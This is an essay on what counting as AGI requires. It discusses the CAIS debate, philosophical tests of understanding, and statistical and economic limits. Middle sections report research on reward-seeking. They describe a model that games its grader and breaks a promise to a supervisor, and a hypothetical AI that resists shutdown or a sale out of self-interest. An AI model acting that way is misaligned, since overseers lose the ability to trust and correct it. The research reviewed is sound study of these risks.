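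Shah pointed out that if AGI means something that can do all the tasks humans can do, then Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is AGI, and Drexler held the same view. The three of them agreed about which tasks the services could do, though they disagreed about other things.

Shah also argued that "maximises expected utility" rules nothing out if we take it literally, because all behaviour maximises some expected utility. We can give a utility of 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to everything else. By this standard, even a brick lying on a building site maximises expected utility. To distinguish agents from services, we have to say something about which outcomes the system aims at, or how it works inside.

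Wei Dai then said he had meant that an AGI's internal thinking resembles a maximiser's. He suggested that a goal-directed AI tries to steer the future according to some order of preference, using a wide range of abilities. Shah wasn't sure that this would fit every AI that might become general. Saying that a calculator prefers correct answers, for example, wouldn't help us understand calculators. He thought the AI systems of 2019 that had learned by trial and error mostly carried out behaviour they couldn't easily adapt when circumstances changed.

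Wei Dai's second attempt reasonably describes the agent that people worry about, but it requires the system to have preferences, which the task definition doesn't. Anyone who adds this requirement has to explain why a system without preferences wouldn't be AGI, or show that no such system could do every task.

### Running a company

Some desk work does seem to consist of pursuing a goal for years. For example, the owner of the engineering consultancy might ask the AI to run the firm while she spends the next ten years sailing, with instructions to keep it profitable and never build anything that might fall down.

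Her instructions leave nearly everything open. The AI has to decide whether the firm should specialise in timber, open an office in Porto or stop bidding for school contracts. It can work out such aims from hers by estimating how each would affect profit and safety. If her two wishes conflict in a way she didn't foresee, it can radio her boat and ask, as a human manager would have to.

A firm's office in Porto might lose money for three years before it earns any, so something has to store the plan and return to it. A single long-lived agent could do this, but so could a series of short tasks. On the first of each month, one service could compare the plan with the accounts, another could propose the next steps and a third could criticise them, after which all three would stop. None of them would need to keep a goal from one month to the next. But to an outside observer, the firm would look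 as if one agent had been working towards a profitable office through three years of losses.

The AI also has to handle surprises. Ngo mentions a hurricane that hits a factory. The consultancy's largest client might go bankrupt in the second year. The AI has to notice this without being asked, then find other clients, cut costs or give up on Porto, depending on which best serves the owner's aims. Finding another way to reach the same outcome when circumstances change is a large part of what we mean by pursuing a goal.

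A system that automates every task humans can do must therefore be able to pursue a long-term goal when someone gives it one. That doesn't mean it must have goals of its own. If the owner comes home and sells the firm, the AI can finish its job by handing over the books and stopping. An AI that wanted the firm to grow for its own sake might try to prevent the sale. Human managers do bring their own goals to work, such as a larger salary, but owners usually see this as a difficulty of employing people, not as part of what they pay for.

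Deciding what to live for is harder to classify. People do it, and it takes thought, but Ana can't delegate the choice of what she will care about, just as Ben can't have her consent to his knee operation for him. An AI should be able to help them think through these decisions, but it doesn't need a life of its own to make choices about.

### Whether anyone stays in charge

Many owners would prefer to keep a human chief executive and have the AI advise her. Ngo thinks this would make less difference than it seems, because the firm has no reason to keep her if she can't improve on the AI's strategy or on how other AIs carry it out. He expects the narrow AIs to merge into one system that decides and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

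Shah tentatively expected people to go on making nearly all the important decisions, at least until AI had helped to achieve things like curing cancer and ending poverty. He compared this to using Google Maps, whose directions he almost always follows, though he checks that they don't lead down a closed road. The check takes little time because the AI does most of the thinking, so a firm with a human in charge needn't fall far behind a firm without one.

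Ngo answered that a person who only checks is like someone with a finger on a stop button. The AI would be in the position of today's chief executives, and the humans in the position of today's boards. Running a company is nearly all intellectual work, so advising on it is about as hard as doing it. Shah replied that we have considerably more control over today's chief executives than people imagine having over a superintelligent AI with a long-term goal. He accepted that an AI in this position would be risky, but thought this was a different worry from an AI that literally maximises something.

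Ngo's picture is the relevant one for the task definition. An AI hasn't automated running a company if the chief executive has to correct its strategy, but it has if it needs only her signature. The firm can then decide whether to keep her, and her control depends on whether she understands what she signs. A board that can follow the plan and dismiss the AI has real power over it, unlike one that approves everything because the reasoning is too difficult.

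The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that competition would erode this kind of control. A "tool AI" only provides information or advice and has to wait for a person to act on its output, so an AI that acts for itself will be faster and cheaper. Branwen also argued that agents are better at learning, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem. Drexler maintains that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions.

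Both can be right about different decisions. A trading firm that waits for someone to approve each of ten thousand trades a day will lose to one that doesn't, but an engineering firm that spends a week considering its annual strategy loses very little. Shah made a similar distinction, accepting the argument about speed for surgery and military uses. Branwen's argument about learning applies more widely, because any AI could benefit from choosing its own experiments. But choosing them only requires the AI to aim at finding something out. The Navier–Stokes agents worked far too fast for a person to approve each step, but OpenAI still gave them their goal.

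### Whether training produces goals

An AI might also acquire goals that nobody gave it. Ngo considered this likely, partly because the only creatures we know to have general intelligence pursue open-ended goals, and evolution produced them through a blind search somewhat like how developers train AI. One commenter replied that the result depends on what the search selects for. Evolution favoured organisms that reproduced, while AI researchers favour programs that make money or impress other researchers, and such programs may well be services.

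Since then, researchers have begun to look for goals in trained models. Their work mostly concerns reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually another program, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The developers want the model to learn to do the task, but it might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards good work.

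Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to distinguish them. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward one style of programming, while the model's users or developers prefer another. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated:

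grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style its grader likes) − (how often the second copy uses that same style, which its grader dislikes)

For example, if the first copy uses the style 80 percent of the time and the second copy 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap is about zero if a model ignores what it has read about both parties, and negative if it sides with its users or developers.

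The team applied this to successive stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later stages tended to side with the grader more, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The team's full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish its task without it. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time if its documents implied that graders reward finishing the task, and 24 percent if they implied that graders reward honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent.

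To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model favoured. But we can't assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect.

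If the effect depends on how varied the training is, it matters most for a system trained to do every task. A habit that suits one kind of task gets stronger only when the model practises that kind, but working out what the grader wants helps with all of them. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and a habit doubles in strength for every 100 rounds in which it helps. With only one kind of task, the special habit and the general one both double ten times. With ten equally common kinds, each special habit doubles once, while the general one still doubles ten times. The general habit then grows 512 times as much as each special one, so it could end up stronger even if it started out hundreds of times weaker.

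Real training is more complicated, since a habit can gain strength only if the model uses it. *Physics of RL* explores the idea with a simple mathematical model. In that model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more variety this takes. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several AI organisations study more generally why some traits become more common during training. They developed a formal way to measure which pressures are responsible and tested it on several models and training methods. They propose using such measurements to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

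Drexler argued in 2019 that reinforcement learning systems don't seek their rewards and needn't produce agents. The o3 results count against the first claim for at least some models, but they are weaker evidence on the second. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that a classic reward-seeker wants a high score on the current episode. An AI that wants a high score on today's task isn't necessarily planning for the next decade. It might be if it wanted the score to avoid being retrained and pursue some other aim later, but Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish this motive from wanting the score for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the unintended things current AIs do to score well as "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly like the behavior of a system that seeks high scores.

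Reward-seeking could also prevent an AI from meeting the task definition. If the AI only makes a footbridge's structural calculations look right, and nobody can check them properly, the bridge may collapse. Such an AI would do well on tests but fail to automate engineering at a professional's error rate.

### The same tasks with different risks

Suppose two suppliers offer AIs that do every intellectual task humans can do, equally well. The first supplier's AI drops each goal when the job is finished. The second supplier's AI has acquired a lasting desire for computing power, and does excellent work because satisfied clients help to pay for more of it. The task definition counts both as AGI, and a client comparing the suppliers' bids wouldn't notice any difference. But the two AIs aren't equivalent in role, because only the second would have a reason to resist if both suppliers decided to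 shut their systems down.

Ngo asked whether a service with a limited goal would seize extra resources if it realised that they would help. Shah thought it would, but hoped that a time limit would keep it from making good use of them. An AI that must finish a set of drawings by Friday has little use for a steelworks, but one with ten years to make a firm profitable might find it very useful. People do both kinds of job, so we can't rely on short deadlines to make a system that covers all human tasks safe.

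A system without goals can still be unsafe. Wei Dai suspected that many services that reduce risk need broad reasoning, while many dangerous ones need only narrow technical skill, so the dangerous ones would probably arrive first. Drexler adds that people could use services to do harm deliberately, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. AI engineers also design goal-directed agents, so a client could ask the first supplier's AI to build something very like the second's.

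## Whether performance is enough without understanding

An AI might design a footbridge that pleases the client, and produce correct calculations and tactful letters, without understanding any of it. Several philosophers think that such a system would only imitate intelligence, however many tasks it could do, and that we therefore shouldn't call it AGI.

### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing wanted to avoid arguing about what "think" means. If common usage settled the meaning, he wrote, we might as well answer "Can machines think?" with an opinion poll. He replaced the question with one about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong just as often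 if a machine took the man's place.

In Turing's imitation game, typed messages let the interrogator ask about almost any subject while excluding physical abilities. Turing didn't want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. His sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess. When the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, the player pauses for thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Such a mistake helps a player pass as human, but the task definition requires good work, whether or not it looks human. A system could therefore meet the definition and still lose Turing's game because it did arithmetic too accurately to pass as human.

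Turing treated winning the imitation game as enough to settle whether a machine thinks, but not as necessary, because a machine might think in its own way and fail to pass for a person. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Johnson reports in an article for the University of California that in March 2025 researchers found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the real people.

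Turing considered the objection that we could know a machine thinks only by being the machine and feeling ourselves think. Closer To Truth's *Turing's Imitation* summarises his reply, which is that by that standard nobody could know that other people think either. In practice we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing saw no reason to demand more of a machine whose conversation is just as good. This is a good reply about fairness, but with other people we have evidence beyond conversation, because we also know that they have brains like ours.

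### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a case in which perfect conversation seems to come without understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room while people outside pass him notes in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but an English rulebook tells him which characters to copy out in reply, based only on their shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, but Searle still doesn't understand a word. A computer also handles symbols by their form alone, so he concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols mean).

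The most common answer to Searle is that he is only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as Ana understands tenders although no single part of her brain does. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. There would then be no system apart from him, and he still wouldn't know what the slips were about.

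It isn't clear that we should trust the man's sense of what is going on. If the rulebook were a language model with a hundred billion weights, producing a single word fragment would take roughly two hundred billion simple arithmetic operations. At one per second, that would take him more than six thousand years, and he might well fail to notice that he was producing part of a remark about the weather. His failure to notice is therefore much weaker evidence that the system doesn't understand the remark, though this doesn't show that it does.

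Other critics suggested that the room lacks understanding because its symbols have no connection with the world, and that a robot with cameras and arms would do better. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols. Others proposed a program that imitates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that he could do the same with water pipes and valves, and that neither he nor the plumbing would understand Chinese. But no individual neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either, so this answer mostly repeats the intuition that the critics question.

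Even if Searle is right, the room answers every question as well as a native speaker, because he set up the example that way. If a client in Chengdu asked it to check the loads on a footbridge, the figures would be correct. His conclusion is about whether anything in the room understands Chinese, so it can't show that a system without understanding would fail at any task.

### A machine that looks everything up

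Searle's rulebook could contain very sophisticated rules, and some people credit it with understanding for that reason. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine with rules so simple that few people are tempted to do the same. It works like this:

1. Take every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite.
2. Programmers keep only the sequences in which one side of the conversation always makes sense. To give that side a consistent personality, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
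3. Someone types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B.
4. The person types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types out the fourth sentence of one of them. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun for exactly that conversation. He extends the example to a robot. The senses can distinguish only a limited number of inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for every possible sequence of sights and sounds.

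Block's machine can handle a new task, unlike the supplier's forty million programs, so the new-task argument doesn't exclude it. If a client types in the law on empty desks, the machine already holds a conversation containing that exact text and a good reply to it.

A defender of the task definition might object that the machine automates nothing, because people did the work on each request in advance. That is true of the machine as Block first describes it, but he adds that the same table could have come into existence through a cosmic accident and would be just as unintelligent. The machine would then still answer every request, though no human had done any of the work.

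Block accepts that an intelligent system could work differently from us. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films but have a completely different psychology, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing the right behaviour don't count as intelligence. In his example, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each grandmaster's moves against the other. Once we learn this, we stop admiring his chess, though his moves are as good as before.

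In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) says that almost everyone who hears the argument agrees with Block about the table, but he disagrees. He supposes that scientists might one day write a program that models a human mind. Another program could then convert it into a table, without anyone thinking up replies. Programmers often speed up software by working out results in advance, and we don't usually say that this changes what the software does. McDermott concludes that the table might be an optimised version of an intelligent program, with the same intelligence and a shorter lifespan. One could answer that the thinking took place while the computer was filling in the table, and that the machine now only plays it back. Still, his example makes it less obvious that a table must lack intelligence.

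### Why nobody could build the table

Block knew that his table would be too big to build. He estimated that an hour's conversation might need 10^1500 entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that the table's size is irrelevant, because defining intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies is a claim about a concept, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. He also suggested that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case the whole table could fit inside a head.

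In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) calculated how soon a lookup table would run out of space. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each additional character roughly doubles the number of texts someone might plausibly write. A thousand characters, or about a minute of speech, therefore allow 2^1000 texts, or about 10^301.

Shieber estimated the available storage by assuming one bit in every cube with sides of 10^-35 metres. Storing information more finely would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. That gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect us has a volume of less than 10^79 cubic metres, so it can hold at most 10^184 bits, which he generously rounded up to 10^200. A table that doubles in size with each character would reach that limit after about 670 characters,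 or 140 words, which is less than a minute of conversation.

A tighter physical limit, based on a region's surface area instead of its volume, allows only about 10^120 bits, enough for a table covering about 400 characters of conversation. Shieber points out that this limit holds however finely matter divides, so Block's table could not fit in a head. Even if the generous estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the table could cover only about 4,000 characters.

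Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates that a machine with storage the size of the universe could hold enough replies for about 37 seconds of conversation. But the machine also has to fetch its replies, and nothing more than 37 light-seconds away could affect a conversation that short. The storage within that distance would hold enough for only 27 seconds. If surface area limits storage capacity, the time falls to about 18 seconds. A sphere a mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would hold enough for less than six seconds.

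The builders might leave out most conversations and hope that nobody starts them. Shieber shows that random testing would expose this. A system that can handle fewer than half of all conversations has less than about a one in 500 chance of handling 75 out of 100 conversations chosen at random. Its chance of handling 750 out of 1,000 is about one in 10^27.

Any system of realistic size that handles open-ended requests must work out most of its answers from something much shorter than a list of them. Pocket calculators do this on a small scale. A table of every sum of two twelve-digit numbers would have about 10^24 entries, but the method for adding them fits on a page. An AI that did every intellectual task would have to compress its answers in the same way, using patterns that many cases share, and generalise to cases nobody had stored.

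Performing every intellectual task humans can do wouldn't prove that a system understands anything. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that language models probably learn "bags of heuristics", or large collections of rules of thumb, for predicting text and have only a superficial understanding of reality. But superficial rules of thumb should fail in unusual cases, and a system that met the task definition would have to handle the many unusual cases that people handle.

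Shieber accepts Block's point that, in principle, good performance doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, since we can conceive of a lookup table that performs well without any. We could add to the definition that the system mustn't rely on an impossibly large table. Block says that anyone who does this has admitted that the inner workings matter, and he is right. But the admission makes little practical difference, because every system that fits in the universe meets the condition, so nobody needs to look inside to check.

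Block also mentions devices that would need no such table, such as a computer that predicts your behaviour by simulating all your neurons, and calls them "arguably" unintelligent. These would be a bigger problem for the task definition, because physics doesn't obviously forbid them. But the claim that they are unintelligent relies on an intuition much like Searle's, and Shieber reports that Block has since said this part of his argument goes too far.

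### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that today's language models already have general intelligence. They start from the idea of a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which is slightly weaker than requiring every task. More precisely, they require breadth (abilities in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no individual person has either.

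Johnson describes how they sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest includes ordinary conversation, the next includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They say that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

The commentary also answers a list of objections, including that language models are "stochastic parrots" that only recombine their training text, that they know nothing but words, and that they have no sense of self. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion among philosophers, gives several of the replies:

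| Objection | Reply by Chen and his co-authors |
|---|---|
| They have no model of the world | Having one only takes the ability to predict what would happen if things were different |
| They have no body | We would call an alien intelligent even if it only spoke to us by radio |
| They have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi answered only when people asked, and could still be intelligent |
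| They make up facts | People have false memories too, and assert them confidently |
| They need too much data | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year |

On understanding, they use an argument like Turing's. We infer that other people understand from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should treat machines the same way.

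The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects in the comments at Daily Nous that a large enough lookup table would meet their definition without being intelligent. He also thinks the comparison with people leaves out relevant information. In a grocery shop, a quick look is enough to tell us that an apple grew on a tree. If we knew that many people had been making imitation fruit, we would need to look harder. Similarly, we already know that a person who talks sensibly has a human brain and grew up among other people, whereas engineers built the language model to produce sensible text.

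Maudlin is right that how a system came about affects what we should infer from a few good answers, which is a reason to test machines more thoroughly than people. The task definition, however, concerns a system that really can do every task. Its origins might help us decide whether to believe that it can, but they don't change what it can do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly warns that an AI may fail at something that looks easy and still have outstanding general intelligence, and that a high score on one kind of task doesn't show that it is good at others.

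Daniel Story noticed that the commentary is inconsistent about bodies. It defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but treats requiring control of a body as a human-centred bias, even though humans can control their bodies. Limiting the definition to intellectual tasks removes the inconsistency. Will Conner suggests a better reason for caring about bodies, that a general intelligence must adapt to feedback from its surroundings. But the AI that filed the desk tax return adapted to such feedback without a body.

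Conner was also unimpressed by the Oracle. He finds it plausible that a general intelligence must form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. An oracle that only answered questions couldn't run a firm for years, so the commentary understates what the task definition requires. However, the definition doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own.

### Consciousness and moral status

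When people say that a machine doesn't really understand, they sometimes mean that it isn't conscious, that it has no experiences such as tasting coffee or feeling pain. The task definition neither requires nor rules out such experiences in an AI that did every intellectual task, so people can accept it whether they think that all such systems would be conscious or that no computer ever will be. Closer To Truth notes that Turing thought there was something mysterious about consciousness but didn't think we had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

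An AI that felt nothing couldn't give a true first-person description of knee pain, but only because it isn't the one in pain, just as Ana can't consent to Ben's operation because she isn't the patient. So this example doesn't show that an intellectual task needs consciousness, though it might seem to. The AI would still have to work out from Ben's description what is wrong with his knee, which is an intellectual task.

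Whether a system is AGI is a separate question from whether it has moral status, meaning that we owe it something for its own sake. We have duties towards a dog because it can suffer, even though it can't do bookkeeping. An AI might do bookkeeping perfectly without having any experiences that anyone could make better or worse. Calling a system AGI therefore doesn't settle whether switching it off would wrong it.

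### What an objector would have to add

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that the *Nature* commentary defines intelligence too broadly. If we defined gold as a yellow metal, we would have to count pyrite as gold. In his view, a definition that mentions only what a system can do likewise fails to separate intelligence from mimicry. He holds that real intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another, and that abilities such as mathematics follow from it. Like Searle, he thinks computers respond only to the physical form of symbols. He compares them to the magicians Penn and Teller, whose methods can only simulate magic, however good their tricks become.

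The comparison with magic works less well for intellectual tasks. A magician who seems to saw a woman in half hasn't done so, but an AI that writes a valid proof has produced a proof, even if it understood none of it. Similarly, an AI that imitates a translator or an accountant well enough produces a real translation or a real set of accounts.

Gold is a better example for Feser. It is a particular element, so a metal made of other atoms wouldn't be gold even if jewellers and dentists could use it in all the same ways. But anything suitably built that carries people across is a footbridge, whatever it is made of. Shieber makes a similar contrast between a cold and fluency in Italian. Peter can fake a cold to get out of school by coughing, because having a cold means having the germ. But if Pietro chats for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say that he is only faking fluency.

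Our reaction to Jones and his chess suggests that "intelligence", as ordinarily used, may be a little like "gold". People who call a system *functionally* AGI allow for this. They claim that it has the abilities and leave open whether it has whatever else intelligence might involve. Someone who replies only that the system doesn't really understand isn't disputing that claim.

An objector could try to name a task that the system can't do because it lacks understanding. Feser says that programs often get "tripped up" when people's words don't match what they mean, for example when someone uses the word "love" without meaning love. But a system that kept making such mistakes would be failing at tasks that people can do, so it wouldn't meet the definition. Feser also accepts that more data might fix these mistakes, but says that this would only make the simulation more convincing. One of his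 readers asked whether there is anything that computers will never be able to do because they lack intelligence. Unless there is, his argument gives no reason to doubt that they could do every task.

An objector could instead argue that "AGI" ought to name an inner property, as "gold" does. That would be reasonable if scientists found that everything we confidently call intelligent works in a particular way, and that the AI works differently. Block thinks words such as "intelligence" may well refer to a natural kind in this way. But his Martian example also made him doubt that any one kind of processing underlies all intelligent behaviour, and he admits he can't say much about the "richness" his table lacks.

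## How one could test for every task, and how far current systems get

A single task that people can do and an AI can't is enough to show that the AI can't do every intellectual task. Showing that it can do them all is harder, because nobody can list them all. New tasks keep appearing as villages and families invent words and jokes, and ordinary tasks combine into new ones. A firm with 1,000 standard procedures can ask for a billion different sequences of three, and an AI that handles each procedure may still get some of the sequences wrong. Testers can therefore only try some tasks and work out what the results imply about the rest.

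### What a thousand tasks can show

Suppose the owner of the engineering consultancy draws 1,000 jobs at random from everything clients asked for last year, and the supplier's AI does all of them well. If the AI would fail a share f of all last year's jobs, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is (1 − f)^1000. She can work out how large f would have to be for that chance to fall to 5 percent:

(1 − f)^1000 = 0.05, so f ≈ 0.003

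She can therefore be 95 percent confident that the AI fails at fewer than about 0.3 percent of the jobs. This follows from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n successes and no failures. Lowering that limit to 0.01 percent would take 30,000 jobs without a failure, and no number of jobs would lower it to zero. If the firm had 200,000 requests last year, a failure rate just under 0.3 percent would still mean nearly 600 failed jobs.

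The figure also applies only to the pool she drew from. Clients often ask for the same things, so most of her sample will be routine. If one request in 100,000 is for a new kind of tax return, her sample has only about a 1 percent chance of including one, even though the AI might fail at all of them. She could instead give every kind of job an equal chance of being sampled, but then someone has to decide what counts as one kind. Tasks missing from her firm's records, such as deciphering unknown scripts, can't be sampled at all.

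Human error complicates the test further. If her engineers used to get 2 percent of jobs wrong, the AI could fail 20 of the 1,000 and still match their error rate. But the engineers' mistakes were probably spread across many kinds of jobs, while the AI's 20 failures might all be drainage plans. In that case, there would still be a task that people can do and the AI can't.

She might learn more by inviting people to look for such gaps, as the interrogator does in Turing's test. If hostile specialists spent a month looking for a task the AI couldn't do and found none, that would be better evidence that it can do every task than success on another thousand random jobs. It wouldn't, however, give her an estimate of the percentage of tasks the AI can do.

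### Can anyone certify AGI?

*The Relativity of AGI* formalizes some of these worries as theorems. It defines AGI relative to a pool of tasks, the probability of drawing each task, a scoring method, and a budget of time and computing power. The most important of its nine conditions is breadth, which requires the system to reach the required score on a randomly drawn task with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate we tolerate.

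The same system can be AGI for one pool of tasks and not for another. Suppose we tolerate failures on 1 percent of tasks, and a system can't do tax returns but never fails on the present pool, which contains none. If tax returns come to make up 1.1 percent of the pool, the system no longer has the breadth that AGI requires. The paper concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can undo AGI, but its proof needs a change larger than the tolerated failure rate.

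This is a problem for definitions that average over tasks. The task definition requires success on every task humans can manage, so it doesn't matter how often each one comes up. A system that can't do tax returns fails it, however many returns are filed each year. We still have to specify the set of tasks, as the paper argues, but not their probabilities.

Another theorem is meant to show that no finite test can settle whether a system is AGI if we don't know the mix of tasks, since the sample might not include the ones it fails. That is right if AGI requires success on every task, but the proof has a gap if we tolerate a few failures. A system that exceeds the tolerated failure rate must fail often enough for a large sample to show it. If the limit is 1 percent, a system above it has less than a one in 20,000 chance of passing 1,000 randomly drawn tasks without a failure. The only systems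 that remain hard to classify are those close to the limit, such as one that fails 0.99 percent of tasks and one that fails 1.01 percent.

No computer program can correctly tell, for every possible AI system, whether it is AGI by reading its description. The proof uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can work out about other programs. It assumes that systems and tasks have finite descriptions, that being AGI depends only on behaviour, and that some possible systems are AGI and others aren't.

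Even if no method can settle whether a system is general for all possible systems, there may be a way to settle it for a particular one. Similarly, some programs can be proved to halt, although no method can decide this for every program. The paper also gives each system a fixed budget. If the pool of tasks is finite too, someone could in principle run the system on every task, and Rice's theorem wouldn't apply. The paper infers that plans for AI to improve itself are "ill-posed" if they rely on the AI certifying its own generality. But an AI that builds its own successor could test it, as engineers test what they build, and accept some risk of being wrong.

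### Why nearly every task isn't every task

Since a sample can show at best that an AI does nearly every task, it is tempting to say that the remainder hardly matters. For equivalence of role, it can matter a great deal. Suppose a footbridge takes an engineer 100 hours, and an AI takes over 90 of them and needs no time at all. She still has to put in the other 10, so she can finish ten footbridges in the time she used to spend on one. In general, if AI does a share p of the hours, output per worker can rise at most 1/(1 − p) times:

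| Share of hours automated | Greatest rise in output per worker |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit from working hours |

Going from 90 to 99 percent allows a greater gain than the first 90 percent did, and automating the last percent removes the limit. The real gain will be smaller if she spends time explaining the job to the AI or checking its work, and it could be larger if she finds a way to skip the steps the AI can't do. Because the formula counts hours, a few failed tasks could severely limit the gain if they are long.

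Economists reach similar conclusions about whole economies. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models production as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. Whatever machines do well becomes cheap and its share of spending falls, as food's has in rich countries, so growth comes to depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve. But if machines did every task, growth would accelerate without limit in some versions of the model.

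Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find a similar break for wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines automate the simplest ones first. If automation is slow enough and there is always more complex work for people to do, wages can rise forever. If the complexity of human tasks has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), add that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time to do the others well. If one bad part spoils the whole product, that can make her remaining work more valuable.

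Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) suggests that it matters which tasks are left. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work. In his model, computers eventually do all of the bottleneck work, people may keep some of the supplementary work, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. An AI that did everything except review restaurants would fail the task definition, but it might still have almost all the effects people expect from AGI. If the one missing task were checking whether bridges are safe, the AI would have a much smaller effect on the consultancy.

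AI research may be the first field to test these models. METR's assessment of Anthropic, summarised in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and found no bottleneck to further acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this refutes the strongest bottleneck views he has seen from economists, because more research labour has already doubled the pace without a shortage of computing power preventing it. He still considers it plausible that such a shortage will matter later. The formula supports his caution, since automating half the hours would be enough to double the pace, and a doubling is therefore little evidence about the other half.

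### A gap of sixty-nine years

AI researchers' forecasts about tasks differ strangely from their forecasts about jobs. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The median date was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

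These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is either a large task or a bundle of smaller ones, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too. People's preference for human priests or jurors can't explain the gap, because both questions excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself. Employers' decisions about adoption can't explain it either, because both questions were about what would be feasible. Different people answered the two questions, so each researcher may have been consistent, but the two groups were presumably very similar.

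One explanation is that "task" makes people think of something short and separate, such as translating a letter, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a chief executive. The researchers who answered about occupations had also just considered several specific jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. If this is why the dates differ, many people who say that AI will soon do "every task" don't mean that it will run a hospital ward for a year. The task definition includes work that long, so evidence about short tasks isn't enough to show that an AI meets it.

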